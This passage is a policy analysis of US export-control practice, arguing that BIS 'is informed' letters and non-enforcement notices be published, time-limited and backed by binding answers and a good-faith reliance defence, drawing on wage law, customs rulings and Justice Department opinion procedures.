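McCaul's bill on "is informed" letters is the most advanced attempt to turn informal requirements into published ones. According to *Cramer, Kim Introduce Legislation to Ensure American Export Security*, from Senator Kevin Cramer's office, the Senate version would end any letter within 60 days unless BIS publishes the restriction. In the House text, the 60 days start only with a licence. The difference matters to a company that stops work when it gets a letter. Global Sanctions reports that Anthropic did so when it suspended access to two of its models.

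The House text also covers "similar targeted regulatory guidance", but only if BIS sends it to a particular person. The text would not have affected the May 2025 press release, which was addressed to everyone.

A non-enforcement notice needs a different remedy from a letter. If the May 2025 notice had expired after 90 days, the worldwide licence requirement would have come back into force in August, and companies that had ignored it for three months would have needed licences. Congress could instead require BIS to list the exact paragraphs it will not enforce, give an end date, and promise not to penalise anyone who follows the notice while it lasts.

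American wage law has included that kind of promise since 1947. An employer sued over unpaid wages has a complete defence if it relied in good faith on a written interpretation from the head of the Labor Department's wage division, even if a court later finds the interpretation wrong. A similar provision in ECRA would have protected the chip seller in most of the situations described above.

A lenient administration could use such a provision to protect its friends from enforcement by the next one. Limiting the defence to public statements that apply to every exporter would reduce that risk. Congress could also exclude sales to companies on the Entity List.

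### Published letters and binding answers

BIS could publish each "is informed" letter after removing the customers' names and the company's sales figures, and withhold only letters about particular suspects. Had it published the H20 letter this way, a rival of Nvidia could have read the exact limits and asked what "combination" meant.

Customs law shows how binding answers could work. An importer can ask US Customs and Border Protection how it will classify a product or what country of origin it will assign. The agency answers many routine questions within 30 days, is bound by each ruling until it changes or revokes that ruling, and has published more than 200,000 rulings in a public database. BIS already has a 30-day deadline for advisory opinions, but it seldom publishes them, and exporters have no effective remedy when an opinion is late.

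Export questions are often harder than customs ones, because the answer may depend on intelligence about the buyer. BIS could still give binding answers on questions of interpretation, such as whether non-enforcement covers Chinese-owned buyers, and leave the exporter to establish the facts about a particular customer. The exporter would lose its protection if it had left something important out of its request.

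Some companies would still not ask BIS for guidance. The Justice Department has long offered opinions on whether a planned transaction would break the law against bribing foreign officials. It must answer within 30 days, and a favourable opinion creates a presumption that the conduct is legal. Yet it has published only a few dozen opinions, probably because companies are reluctant to describe a doubtful deal to a prosecutor. BIS would get more questions if Export Administration answered them and could not share them with Export Enforcement unless the company had lied.

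If BIS received 500 questions a year and each took two working days to answer, it would need about five people for the work. At the $308,000 per engineering post in BIS's budget request, they would cost around $1.5 million a year, less than 1 per cent of the increase the bureau wants for 2027. It would be harder to find five people who know both the chips and the regulations well enough for BIS to stand by their answers.
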